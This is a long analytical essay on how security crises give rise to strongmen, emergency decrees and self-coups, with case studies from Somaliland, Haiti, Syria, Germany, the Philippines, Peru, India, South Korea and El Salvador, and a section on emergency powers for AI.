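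Wantchekon calculates that nearly 40% of civil wars between 1945 and 1993 led to a higher democracy score. A higher score does not necessarily mean a democracy, and most of the wars brought no improvement, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a strongman can end anarchy.

Somaliland, in the north-west of Somalia, reached a settlement with much less outside help. The rebel movement that had freed it from Somalia's dictator chose not to impose its rule on the other clans, and Somaliland then declared independence in 1991. In 1993 about 150 clan elders met for several months in the town of Borama, where they chose a civilian president and created a parliament with one chamber for elders. Livestock merchants lent the new government money, and customs duties from the port of Berbera helped pay former militiamen.

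Despite the settlement, clan militias fought the government between 1994 and 1996. But in 2003 a presidential candidate who lost by 80 votes on the first official count eventually accepted defeat, and in 2024 the opposition won the presidency. Somaliland has nonetheless postponed several elections, and in 2023 it lost part of its east to clan forces that wanted to remain in Somalia. Like Mogadishu's merchants, Somaliland's wanted safe roads, but they funded a government that no single armed group controlled.

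### Haiti's gangs

Haiti has had years of disorder without anyone gaining control of the country. It last elected a president, Jovenel Moïse, in 2016, and gunmen assassinated him in 2021. In early 2024 gangs that had fought one another formed an alliance called Viv Ansanm, attacked prisons and the main airport, and forced the prime minister to resign. The United Nations counted more than 5,600 killings that year. By 2025 the gangs held most of the capital, Port-au-Prince.

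Haitians badly wanted order. In 2023 crowds in the capital began killing suspected gang members, and neighbourhoods formed self-defence groups. But nobody could impose order nationally. The government had abolished the army in 1995 and was only slowly rebuilding it. The gangs lived on kidnapping, road tolls, extortion and payments from politicians and businesspeople, none of which required them to govern well. The former policeman Jimmy Chérizier spoke for their alliance, but its members kept their own men and territory. Foreign governments would also probably have fought any gang leader who seized the presidency. In September 2025 the United Nations Security Council authorised a larger international force against the gangs. The mandate of Haiti's transitional council ended in February 2026 with no elected president to replace it.

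### Syria after Assad

Syria had been divided for years when Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that had once belonged to al-Qaeda, overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The campaign took less than two weeks because Assad's army barely fought and his Russian and Iranian allies did little to save him.

HTS had prepared for government in the north-western province of Idlib. It had defeated or absorbed rival rebels, run courts and ministries, and taxed trade across the Turkish border, while Turkish troops in the province deterred Assad from attacking. In January 2025 rebel commanders met and named HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, interim president and suspended the constitution. A temporary constitution, adopted in March, set a five-year transition and let him appoint a third of the legislature. In October local electoral bodies, not the public, began choosing the rest.

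This concentrated power but did not make everyone safe. In March 2025 fighters allied with the government took part in massacres on the coast that killed about 1,400 people, most of them civilians from the Alawite minority to which Assad belongs. In July fighting around the mainly Druze city of Suwayda killed more than 1,000 people. In January 2026 government forces seized most of the north-eastern territory held by Kurdish-led forces, whose leaders agreed to merge their troops into the national army.

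By early 2026, Sharaa had gathered far more power than any other Syrian leader, but the transition had four years left. Foreign governments that had lifted sanctions also had some influence over him. Syria could become another dictatorship, though he had reason to bargain with the groups that still distrusted him.

### Why the outcomes differed

The balance of force better explains why only some of these countries got a strongman than the desire for order does, since people wanted order in all of them. The Taliban and the Chinese Nationalists had disciplined fighters and foreign support that their rivals could not match. The Taliban imposed clerical rule, and the Nationalists imposed one-party rule. In El Salvador and Somaliland, no group could dominate the others without sacrificing more than it was willing to.

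A stalemate can also last for years. It seems more likely to end in negotiation when armed groups need people to farm, trade and pay taxes, and when someone all sides trust can oversee the deal. Elders filled that role in Somaliland, and the United Nations did in El Salvador. Armed groups that live on kidnapping, diamonds or foreign money have less to gain from peace. This account fits the cases, but they are few, and the balance of force is hard to judge in advance. Most observers thought Assad had largely won Syria's war until his army collapsed.

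Foreign governments changed several of the outcomes. Pakistan helped bring a ruler to power in Afghanistan, Ethiopia removed one in Somalia, and peacekeepers in Liberia eventually made it safer to vote against the man people feared.

### How much of this applies to rich countries

Little of this history applies directly to rich countries. They typically collect about a third of their national income in tax, and their soldiers and police far outnumber any criminal group. A movement that began by clearing checkpoints would soon face the army. Merchants in these countries can also take disputes to court, so they have less need for a movement that provides its own judges.

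Hackers who use AI would also find it hard to become rulers the way Congolese militias did. A militia has to stay where people can see it to tax them and keep rivals out. A hacker usually wants to remain anonymous and cannot stop other hackers from attacking the same victim, so paying one buys little protection. AI-enabled crime could therefore make life very insecure without producing a group that gains from ending it.

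The merchants' experience is more relevant. Companies that face frequent attacks may pay one capable protector because that is cheaper than defending themselves separately, and could then be unable to leave. A rich country's courts and regulators could still restrain that protector, which nobody in Mogadishu could do in 2006. Those checks would be much weaker if the government depended on the same company for its own security.

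The danger is greater in countries where the state already controls little territory. If AI gives armed groups there better weapons, forged documents or stolen money, it could prolong a stalemate by strengthening all of them, or break the stalemate by giving one group a decisive advantage.

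## Security crises as the occasion for emergency rule and self-coups

A gang or militia is unlikely to defeat a rich country's army, but a president or prime minister already commands it. Most countries also have laws that allow a state of emergency, which temporarily expands executive power or suspends rights. These laws are useful because a parliament cannot debate every order during a flood or an invasion, but they also give a leader who wants to remove checks on power a lawful way to begin.

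A leader can turn a working state into a dictatorship in five steps, and other people can interrupt each of them:

| Step | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| A crisis occurs, or the leader claims that one has | Investigators or reporters expose a false claim |
| The leader invokes emergency powers | The law sets narrow grounds or requires the cabinet's consent |
| The leader bypasses courts and the legislature | Judges and legislators keep working and overrule the leader |
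| Soldiers, police and officials obey | They refuse or delay |
| The government renews the measures or makes them ordinary law | The powers expire, or voters remove the government |

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office lawfully seizes extra-constitutional power, sometimes overnight, as when Uruguay's president closed parliament with the army's help in 1973. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on their power step by step, sometimes over years and usually through formally legal acts. Bermeo (2016) argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* that self-coups, which she calls executive coups, had become rarer since the Cold War while aggrandizement had become more common. Aggrandizement is harder to resist because no single change to a court or election law looks like the end of democracy.

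### Germany, 1933

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, leading a coalition, after the Nazis had won a third of the vote in an election. On 27 February a fire destroyed much of the Reichstag, the parliament building. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist, at the scene. Most historians think he acted alone, though some suspect that Nazis were involved. Hitler called the fire the start of a communist uprising, but no uprising followed.

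The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech and assembly and let the police hold people without trial. He used Article 48 of the constitution, which presidents had invoked more than 200 times since 1919. The Reichstag could cancel such decrees, but when it did so in 1930, Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued the decree in revised form. In 1932 he issued about 60 emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws. Germans were therefore used to rule by decree before Hitler took office.

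Police arrested thousands of communists, with help from Nazi stormtroopers whom the government had made auxiliary policemen. Even so, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote on 5 March. With their nationalist allies they held 340 of the 647 seats, or 53%, but the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, needed a two-thirds majority. The 81 Communist deputies could not attend because they were in custody, in hiding or abroad. Stormtroopers crowded the building, and the Catholic Centre Party voted yes after Hitler promised to respect the Church's rights. The act passed on 23 March by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against.

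The Enabling Act was supposed to expire after four years, but a Reichstag with no opposition members renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. The Reichstag Fire Decree stayed in force until 1945. Fear of communism helped Hitler, but most voters had still chosen other parties. He depended more on his control of the police and on a president willing to sign the decree.

### The Philippines, 1972

Ferdinand Marcos was in his second term as president of the Philippines in 1972, and the constitution barred a third. The country faced a communist insurgency, and a grenade attack on an opposition rally the year before had killed nine people. On the evening of 22 September, gunmen fired on the official car of the defence secretary, Juan Ponce Enrile, who was riding in another vehicle and was unhurt. Marcos wrote in his diary that the attack made martial law necessary, and he announced it the next day.

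Marcos's proclamation of martial law was dated 21 September, the day before the ambush. In 1986, after turning against Marcos, Enrile said the ambush had been faked, but in his 2012 memoir he insisted it was real. Either way, Marcos had prepared martial law before it happened. The earlier bombings were real, and they probably made the ambush easier to believe.

Soldiers arrested Marcos's leading rivals and closed newspapers and broadcasters, and the existing Congress never met again. In January 1973 local assemblies approved a new constitution by a show of hands. Most Supreme Court justices thought this vote did not meet the legal requirements, yet the court ruled in March that the new constitution faced no further judicial obstacle. By then the government had been following it for two months, and the court had no force of its own to stop it.

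Marcos formally lifted martial law in 1981 but kept the power to make laws by decree. He fell in February 1986, when part of the army rebelled, with Enrile among its leaders, and huge crowds protected the rebels. The officers who could have refused to carry out martial law in 1972 did not break with Marcos until more than 13 years later.

### Peru, 1992

Peru is the best evidence that a frightened public will approve of a self-coup. By April 1992 the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path had been at war with the state for almost 12 years and were setting off car bombs in the capital, Lima. Peruvians had also lived through hyperinflation. President Alberto Fujimori, elected in 1990, had no majority in Congress. On 5 April he announced on television that he was closing Congress and reorganising the courts, and the army sent troops to enforce his orders.

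In polls that the firm Apoyo conducted in Lima, Fujimori's approval rose from between 50% and 60% in March to about 80% in April, a much bigger change than the typical rally effect after a terrorist attack. About 70% of people approved of closing Congress, and almost 90% approved of reorganising the courts. However, many Peruvians despised Congress and the courts for reasons other than the war, including corruption. Some may also have been wary of telling a stranger that they opposed the president while soldiers were on the streets. The army had taken Fujimori's side before anyone could poll the public, so public approval explains how he kept power better than how he seized it.

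Fujimori already had legal powers to fight the guerrillas before he closed Congress. In 1991, Congress had let him make security laws by decree, though it then tried to amend or repeal some of them. Police captured Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in September 1992, after which the insurgency declined. The police unit that found him had been tracking the group since 1990, so it probably did not need Congress to be closed, but Fujimori still got much of the credit.

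Foreign governments cut aid and pressed Fujimori to restore elections. A new Congress with a majority of his supporters met at the end of the year, and voters approved a new constitution in 1993. He won re-election in 1995 and governed until 2000, when a video of his intelligence chief bribing a congressman brought down the government.

Another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, tried to dissolve Congress in December 2022, hours before it was to vote on removing him. The army and police refused to support him, Congress removed him the same day, and he was in custody by evening. He was much less popular than Fujimori and could not cite a war as justification. Officers may have refused partly because they saw how little support he had, so comparing the two cases cannot separate the effect of public opinion from that of the army's decision.

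### India, 1975–1977

In India almost every check failed, but democracy still returned. In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament. Late on 25 June, the president signed a declaration of emergency, citing "internal disturbance". Gandhi told her cabinet the next morning, after police had arrested opposition leaders and officials had cut the electricity to newspapers in Delhi.

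Over the following months, the government detained more than 100,000 people without trial. With many opposition members in jail, Parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from reviewing the prime minister's election, and later postponed the general election. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not ask a judge to review their detention.

The emergency ended because Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win. Her party lost heavily, she lost her own seat, and she gave up power. Censorship may have contributed to her mistake by keeping criticism from her as well as from the public. A future ruler who used AI to monitor private conversations might judge public opinion more accurately and avoid such an election.

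*Democracy in Trouble* found that this kind of escape is fairly typical. It pairs democracies that survived attacks by their own leaders with similar ones that did not. In the democracies that survived, leaders lost office through their own errors, including policy blunders and miscalculations. If so, a democracy's survival may depend as much on its leader's incompetence as on its constitution.

India's new government also made another emergency harder to declare. A 1978 constitutional amendment replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring one. It also required written advice from the cabinet, and a two-thirds vote in parliament within a month and again every six months.

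### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of "anti-state" activity. He ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of the assembly building, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025). Enough lawmakers got past the soldiers and police to hold a vote, and they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to comply with such a vote, and the cabinet lifted the decree about six hours after Yoon announced it.

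The law mattered because the Assembly could still meet. The Constitutional Court later attributed that partly to citizens who resisted the troops and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Many South Koreans remembered the military governments of the 1970s and 1980s, and soldiers in countries without such memories might be less reluctant. There was also no visible crisis that night to make the decree seem necessary.

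Yoon had apparently tried to create a security crisis. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeals court found he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke an attack that would serve as a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 the court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, down from 30, partly because it took a narrower view of what counts as benefiting an enemy.

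That is only one of his trials. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. Conservative appointees joined the decision, which Daniel Sneider, a lecturer at Stanford University, considered important in such a polarised country, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) gives the date of the verdict as 26 January 2027.

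In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon, making it final. His offences included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate on martial law, falsifying the proclamation, and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Yoon had called only 11 ministers to his office, and several testified that he simply informed them of his decision. Like Gandhi's cabinet in 1975, they had little chance to stop the declaration.

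The aftermath has also strained the courts. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court voted nine to three to overturn the former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for helping Yoon, because prosecutors had not sufficiently proved his intent. It left other findings against Han in place and sent the case back to a lower court. According to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, the ruling party accused the chief justice of "judicial insurrection", and some of its leaders threatened to seek his impeachment. Removing a judge over an unwelcome verdict would weaken the institution that had helped to end Yoon's rule.

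The share of South Koreans who call the declaration an insurrection has also fallen quickly in polls (udn Global, 2026, *南韓戒嚴風暴2週年*), although progressive parties have since won national and local elections. On the second anniversary, the new president, Lee Jae Myung, promised safeguards that would include constitutional reform (Ji, 2026, *Two years on, Lee vows to make another insurrection unthinkable*). Reform had not gone far by then. In mid-November, the Assembly's speaker had announced that the legislature would lead the revision and had ruled out a consecutive term for Lee (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*). That assurance matters because leaders elsewhere have used constitutional revision to stay in power.

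### How often emergencies damage democracy

These cases are famous because they threatened democracy, so they cannot show how dangerous a typical emergency is. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The revised study, *Autocratization by Decree*, published in a journal in 2021, put the figure at 75%. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of eroding in a given year, an emergency would raise it to between 6% and 7%, so most emergencies would still do no lasting damage.

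The figures also do not show that emergencies cause the damage. A war or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and can weaken democracy by other routes. Leaders who already intend to weaken democracy also have more reason to declare one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 governments have such leaders. Half of those 200 declare an emergency, and democracy declines in 40% of them whether they do or not. Of the other 800 governments, 10% declare an emergency, and democracy declines in 5% of them, again whether they do or not. The result would be:

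| | Governments | Cases of decline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declared | 180 | 44 | 24% |
| No emergency | 820 | 76 | 9% |

Democratic decline could be more than two and a half times as common under an emergency even if emergencies had no effect. Researchers can adjust for wars and recessions, but they can't directly measure what a leader intends. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever because they think it may be a symptom of a democracy in trouble and also make the trouble worse. The cases of Gandhi and Marcos support both possibilities, since each had personal reasons to want more power before any emergency, but neither could have jailed so many rivals so quickly without one.

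Democracy can also decline after attacks without a declared emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* compares three routes from terrorism to democratic decline: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive security apparatus, and a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two are more likely. Governments can also use powers that resemble emergency powers without declaring an emergency, and a study that counted only formal emergencies would miss these cases. The Israel Democracy Institute, for example, describes presidential orders under India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as amounting to undeclared rule by decree.

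Self-coups are rarer and easier to spot, but researchers still disagree about which events to count. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, drew on eight international datasets, found large discrepancies, and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year worldwide. Studies generally find that most attempts succeed, by some estimates about four in five, compared with roughly half of ordinary coups. Incumbents have the advantage of already commanding the army and being able to choose when to act.

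The failure of South Korea's attempted self-coup was therefore unusual, but the high success rate does not mean that a self-coup in a democracy will probably succeed. Many self-coups happen in existing autocracies, where no independent court or legislature can resist. Leaders in strong democracies may rarely try because they expect to fail, and a plan that generals privately reject may never become public.

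### Expiry dates and rising majorities

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date, which forces a government to justify its powers again. It is weak when those who benefit from the powers also decide whether to renew them, as Germany's experience with the Enabling Act showed. In 2016 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, declared an economic emergency that was supposed to be temporary but, according to The Fulcrum, never truly ended. The opposition-controlled legislature rejected it, but a Supreme Court friendly to Maduro let it stand.

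A government can also keep emergency powers after the emergency expires. Turkey's state of emergency after the failed coup of July 2016 lasted two years, and parliament then wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. By the time Lührmann and Rooney wrote *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, international observers no longer considered Turkey democratic.

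In the United States, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, so in practice ending one against the president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

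The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed nearly the reverse in his 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution*. The executive could act alone at first, but keeping the powers would need a larger majority each time:

| Period | Support needed | Opponents who could end it in a legislature of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Until the legislature can meet | The executive alone | None |
| About the next two months | A majority | 50 |
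| The following two months | 60% | 41 |
| The following two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

An 80% vote to extend an emergency should not be hard to reach when everyone accepts the emergency as real, but if it serves mainly the governing party, the opposition could end it after a few months. South Africa's constitution has a mild version of this rule, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

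The rule works only if opponents can vote. The Enabling Act won 83% of the votes cast, enough to pass even Ackerman's highest threshold. But it won the votes of only 69% of the 647 elected members, some of whom the police had arrested or driven into hiding. Thresholds should therefore be a share of all elected members, including those who are absent. Even then, the rule would not restrain a leader whose party holds nearly every seat, such as Nayib Bukele in El Salvador. A government could also let one emergency lapse and declare another, unless a court stopped it.

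Ackerman's rule has a drawback in a long crisis. If AI-enabled attacks went on for years, 21 legislators out of 100 could end emergency powers that the other 79 thought necessary, or demand unrelated concessions for their votes. The majority would be tempted to put the powers into ordinary law, where the rule would not apply.

### Emergency powers for AI

Governments have begun to plan for emergencies that involve AI. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, co-introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, would require companies to build a way to shut down their AI systems. California and members of Congress made further emergency proposals in November 2026. Bureau of AI's *Emergency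 AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that none of these newer proposals is law, and that a shutdown power is of little use unless someone has defined what evidence triggers it and tested whether it works.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) warned in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that growing concern about catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers when no emergency has occurred. That concern is widespread. According to Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half want a pause in its development.

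The threat of a catastrophe has no obvious end date, so powers meant to prevent one could be hard to give up. Something similar happened in Germany, where years of government by decree made the decree after the Reichstag fire look less exceptional than it was. But an order to switch off one company's model is a much smaller step than suspending freedom of speech, and nobody can yet test Frazier's warning.

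The case for fast executive action is strongest when an attack spreads by itself. If a program has taken over 100 machines and the number doubles every hour, stopping it after three hours would limit it to 800 machines, while waiting 12 hours would let it reach about 410,000. A legislature might need days to meet. The Civitas Institute replies that "public anxiety does not excuse any presidential act." It argues that Congress has had since 2022 to pass laws on the deployment of AI and that its failure to do so does not invite a president to act alone.

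Both points can be right if the legislature grants narrow powers in advance. In 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer infected most of the machines vulnerable to it within about ten minutes, too fast for either a president or a parliament to respond. The most useful power against an attack like that is permission for technicians to disconnect particular systems at once, with a judge reviewing the order afterwards, and the need for speed does not justify detaining opponents or closing newspapers.

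Wide access to AI makes it harder to draft narrow emergency powers. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so stopping one could require authority over data centres, internet providers and perhaps people's homes. A shutdown mechanism might also create new dangers. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes Lieu's bill on the ground that it would make a catastrophe more likely.

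Cyberattacks also make convenient pretexts because the evidence about them is often secret and held by the government, whereas journalists could at least examine Enrile's car and compare the dates. A month after the bank break-ins came to light, South Korean investigators had not identified who was behind them. A leader could use such a delay to name a culprit and claim powers that would be hard to take back once the truth came out. An independent body with access to the evidence would make a false accusation riskier for the leader, though it would probably report too late to stop the first decree.

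AI could also weaken the check that helped most in South Korea, people's reluctance to carry out unlawful orders. A lecture published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that American presidents have never fully controlled the federal bureaucracy, because nobody can supervise millions of employees, and that AI is about to change this. An AI system could check whether every official was carrying out an order, or carry it out without them. Designers could instead build systems that refuse plainly illegal orders or report them to a court, but the government buying the systems would have to want that.

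## El Salvador's emergency rule by popular consent

Marcos, Gandhi and Yoon each declared an emergency when they were in political trouble, but President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador was politically secure when his country declared one in March 2022. His allies already controlled the legislature and the highest court, and more than 80% of people approved of him. Few modern strongmen have had such clear public approval. The emergency was still in force in late 2026. By then police and soldiers had arrested more than 90,000 people, and the constitution no longer limited how long Bukele could stay in office.

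### How Bukele gathered power

Two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, grew up in El Salvador after the United States deported young gang members there in the 1990s. Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues describe in *Crime Impacts of El Salvador’s Crackdown Policy* (2026) how the gangs came to control neighbourhoods, collect their own taxes through extortion and fight the police. Crossing from one gang's territory into another's could get a person killed. In 2015, the worst year, the country of about six million people had more than 6,600 homicides.

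Bukele, a former mayor of the capital, won the presidency in February 2019 with 53% of the vote, according to the journal American Affairs. His party had no seats in the Legislative Assembly. On 9 February 2020 he walked into the Assembly with armed soldiers and police to press lawmakers to approve a loan for security equipment. The lawmakers did not give in, and the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court ordered him not to use the army in this way.

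Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won two-thirds of the Assembly seats in the February 2021 election. On 1 May, its first day, the new Assembly dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general. That summer it passed a law forcing out older judges, about a third of the judiciary. In September the new constitutional judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although earlier judges had read the constitution as forbidding it.

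The emergency came six months later. Gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, 62 of them on 26 March. The next day the Assembly suspended freedom of association and let security forces detain people without a judge's warrant. It also doubled the maximum penalty for gang membership to 40 years. By December the prison population had grown from 40,000 to 100,000. Each decree lasts 30 days, but the Assembly has renewed the emergency every month, for the 55th time in September 2026, according to Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026).

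In February 2024 Bukele won re-election with about 85% of the vote, and his party took 54 of the Assembly's 60 seats. On 31 July 2025 the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite presidential re-election, lengthen terms from five years to six and abolish runoffs. The next general election will take place on 28 February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *Bukele podrá buscar un tercer mandato, el Salvador convoca a elecciones* (2026). El Mostrador's *Bukele dice que “necesitamos seis años más” en el poder* (2026) reports that Bukele has accepted his party's nomination and says the country needs "six more years".

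### What the official figures leave out

The official homicide count has fallen almost continuously since 2015. The figures up to 2023 are from El Salvador Info's *El Salvador Homicide Rate in 2025*, and the last figure is from The Tico Times' *El Salvador reports record low homicide numbers due to gang crackdown* (2026).

| Year | Homicides | Per 100,000 people | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6,656 | 103 | The peak |
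| 2018 | 3,346 | 50.4 | Last full year before Bukele |
| 2021 | 1,147 | 18.1 | Last full year before the emergency |
| 2023 | 154 | 2.4 | First full year under the emergency |
| 2025 | 82 | 1.3 | Third full year |

The government has kept detailed crime statistics secret since 2022, so outsiders cannot check the later figures. El Salvador Now's *Discrepancy Persists in El Salvador’s Violent Death Toll Since 2022* (2025), a translation of a newspaper investigation, reports that officials leave out certain deaths when they count murder-free days, including those of suspected gang members who die in shoot-outs with police, prisoners who die violently, and missing people who are found dead. Police announced 36 violent deaths for January to July 2025, while internal government reports counted 45.

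The dispute over El Salvador's homicide figures is about how far killings fell. *The Problem With El Salvador's Crime Numbers* (Giles, 2024) estimates that there were 288 homicides in 2023, nearly twice the official number but still 75% below the official count for 2021. *Homicides up in Guyana and Haiti in 2025* (CaribMagPlus, 2026) summarises a review by the research organisation InSight Crime, which also criticises the narrow definition of homicide but concludes that the crackdown dismantled both gangs and that neither shows signs of returning.

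The government counted 91,296 arrests up to 15 February 2026, according to El Salvador Now's *State has no record of arrests and releases* (2026). That is roughly one for every 70 people in the country. Amnesty International (2026) found that police made many of the arrests without a warrant or prior investigation. El Salvador Now's *More Than 33,000 People Detained by Bukele* (2026) reports that 36% of those captured had no gang ties in police intelligence files. Someone with no recorded ties might still belong to a gang, but the courts have done little to find out. One mass trial, which began in December 2026, had 564 defendants.

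Muth's *Inside El Salvador's prisons* reports that the legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario had documented 537 deaths in custody by 17 June 2026. The official homicide counts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 total only 350. Some of the prisoners died of illness, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the prison deaths are too numerous to treat as a minor harm of the policy. The attorney general said in 2023 that his office had investigated 142 deaths and found no crime in any of them. Three years later, his office told a newspaper that it had no record of such investigations, according to El Salvador Now's *Authorities say they have no investigations into deaths* (2026).

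### Why the killing fell

Between 2015 and 2025, annual homicides fell by 6,574. Half of that fall came before Bukele took office, about a third between 2018 and 2021, and only a sixth after the emergency began. In percentage terms, however, the declines grew larger, from 50% in the first period to 66% in the second and 93% in the third. The emergency therefore looks more effective when the decline is measured in percentages than in the number of homicides.

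Deals with the gangs probably explain part of the earlier decline. Such a deal had worked before, when an earlier government helped arrange a truce between the gangs in 2012 and homicides fell to 2,594, from 4,371 in 2011. The truce then broke down, and killings reached a record in 2015. In 2020 the Salvadoran news site El Faro reported that Bukele's officials were negotiating with MS-13 in the prisons, and in December 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned two of those officials, saying they had offered gang leaders benefits in return for fewer killings. The government denies the allegations. GZERO Media's *Has El Salvador solved its crime problem?* adds that strict coronavirus lockdowns may have reduced violence in 2020, as they seem to have done elsewhere in Latin America.

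El Faro later published recordings in which one of the sanctioned officials attributed the March 2022 massacre to the collapse of the deal. If he was right, the government helped create the crisis that justified its emergency. That is close to the protection racket Tilly described, although nobody has shown that the government wanted the killings. His account would also mean that Bukele won his decisive majority in 2021 partly because of a calm that the gangs could end at any time.

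The emergency nevertheless had a large effect of its own. Santos and colleagues compared El Salvador with a weighted blend of Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico that had closely matched its homicide rate until March 2022. In the next quarter El Salvador recorded 1.0 homicides per 100,000 people and the blend 5.0, which suggests the emergency cut homicides by about 80%. A comparison of regions of El Salvador with regions of Honduras gave a cut of 48%. Street robbery fell by 29%, but assault, vehicle theft and other theft showed no clear change. Both homicide estimates rely on police figures, so undercounting probably inflates them. But if a deal had been holding killings down and then collapsed, El Salvador might have become much more violent than the blend without the emergency, so the 80% estimate could also be too low.

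Santos and colleagues attribute about half of the 48% reduction in homicides to mass detention. They found that homicides fell by 0.15% for each 1% rise in detentions, and multiplied this by a 150% rise to get 23%. Multiplying like this is accurate only for small changes. If each further 1% rise in detentions lowers homicides by 0.15%, a 150% rise lowers them by about 13%, which is closer to 30% of the total reduction. The rest might come from gang members hiding or fleeing, or from soldiers on the streets. This leaves open whether fewer, better-chosen arrests would have done nearly as well.

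The biggest change under the emergency was probably in who controlled the neighbourhoods. A gang that agrees to kill fewer people can still collect extortion money. The emergency broke both the extortion and the gangs' organisation, which Santos and colleagues write had survived Bukele's first three years largely intact.

Bukele was already dominant when the emergency began, because he had taken control of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general's office ten months earlier. That control did not directly reduce crime, but it meant that no independent court could strike down the decree, narrow it or order releases. The emergency then helped him keep and extend his power, though how much is uncertain because he was already very popular before it. He campaigned on it in 2024, and the Assembly elected that year removed the limit on his terms.

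### What Salvadorans agreed to

In a poll published in December 2026 by the newspaper La Prensa Gráfica, 88.1% of respondents approved of Bukele's performance and 8.7% disapproved. *Latest poll results in El Salvador* (Muth, 2026) reports that his approval has stayed between 80% and 90% throughout his presidency, and that people overwhelmingly give security as the reason. Only 3.2% intended to vote for an opposition presidential candidate.

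Fear makes such answers hard to interpret. El Salvador Now's *Exile, prison or the law* (2025) reports that nearly six in ten Salvadorans told Iudop, the polling institute of the Central American University, that they feared reprisals for criticising the government. Iudop (2024) also found that 74% of people had become more careful about sharing their opinions of the emergency, and they may be careful with interviewers too.

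If 60% of Salvadorans are afraid but report approving of Bukele as often as everyone else, and a quarter of those frightened approvers are lying, his real approval is about 75%. For him to lack a majority, more than 70% of them would have to be lying. That is possible but hard to believe, because other evidence also suggests that most Salvadorans support him. His party won its two-thirds majority in 2021, while independent judges were still in office and before any mass arrests. In 2024 he did even better among Salvadorans voting abroad, where the police could not reach them, than among those at home.

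People also had good reason to be grateful. Muth, an American who writes about the country, says almost everyone there has a story of someone wrongly arrested, but they also remember paying extortion and being afraid to cross a street. Nearly everybody became safer, while the arrests mostly harmed young men from poor neighbourhoods and their families, so a majority could approve of the policy out of self-interest.

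It is much less clear whether Salvadorans agreed to give up democracy. In Iudop's 2024 survey, more than 75% did not understand the rights that the emergency had suspended, including the right to a defence and the limit on detention without charge. El Salvador Now's *Population cites arbitrary arrests as a failure of the regime* (2024) reports that 36.6% named the detention of innocent people as a failure of the emergency that year, while 41.6% saw no failure. In the December 2026 poll, only 3.1% mentioned arbitrary arrests or human rights as one of Bukele's main failures. The gap does not necessarily mean that people stopped caring, because people asked about a whole presidency are more likely to complain about other problems, such as prices, than people asked only about the emergency.

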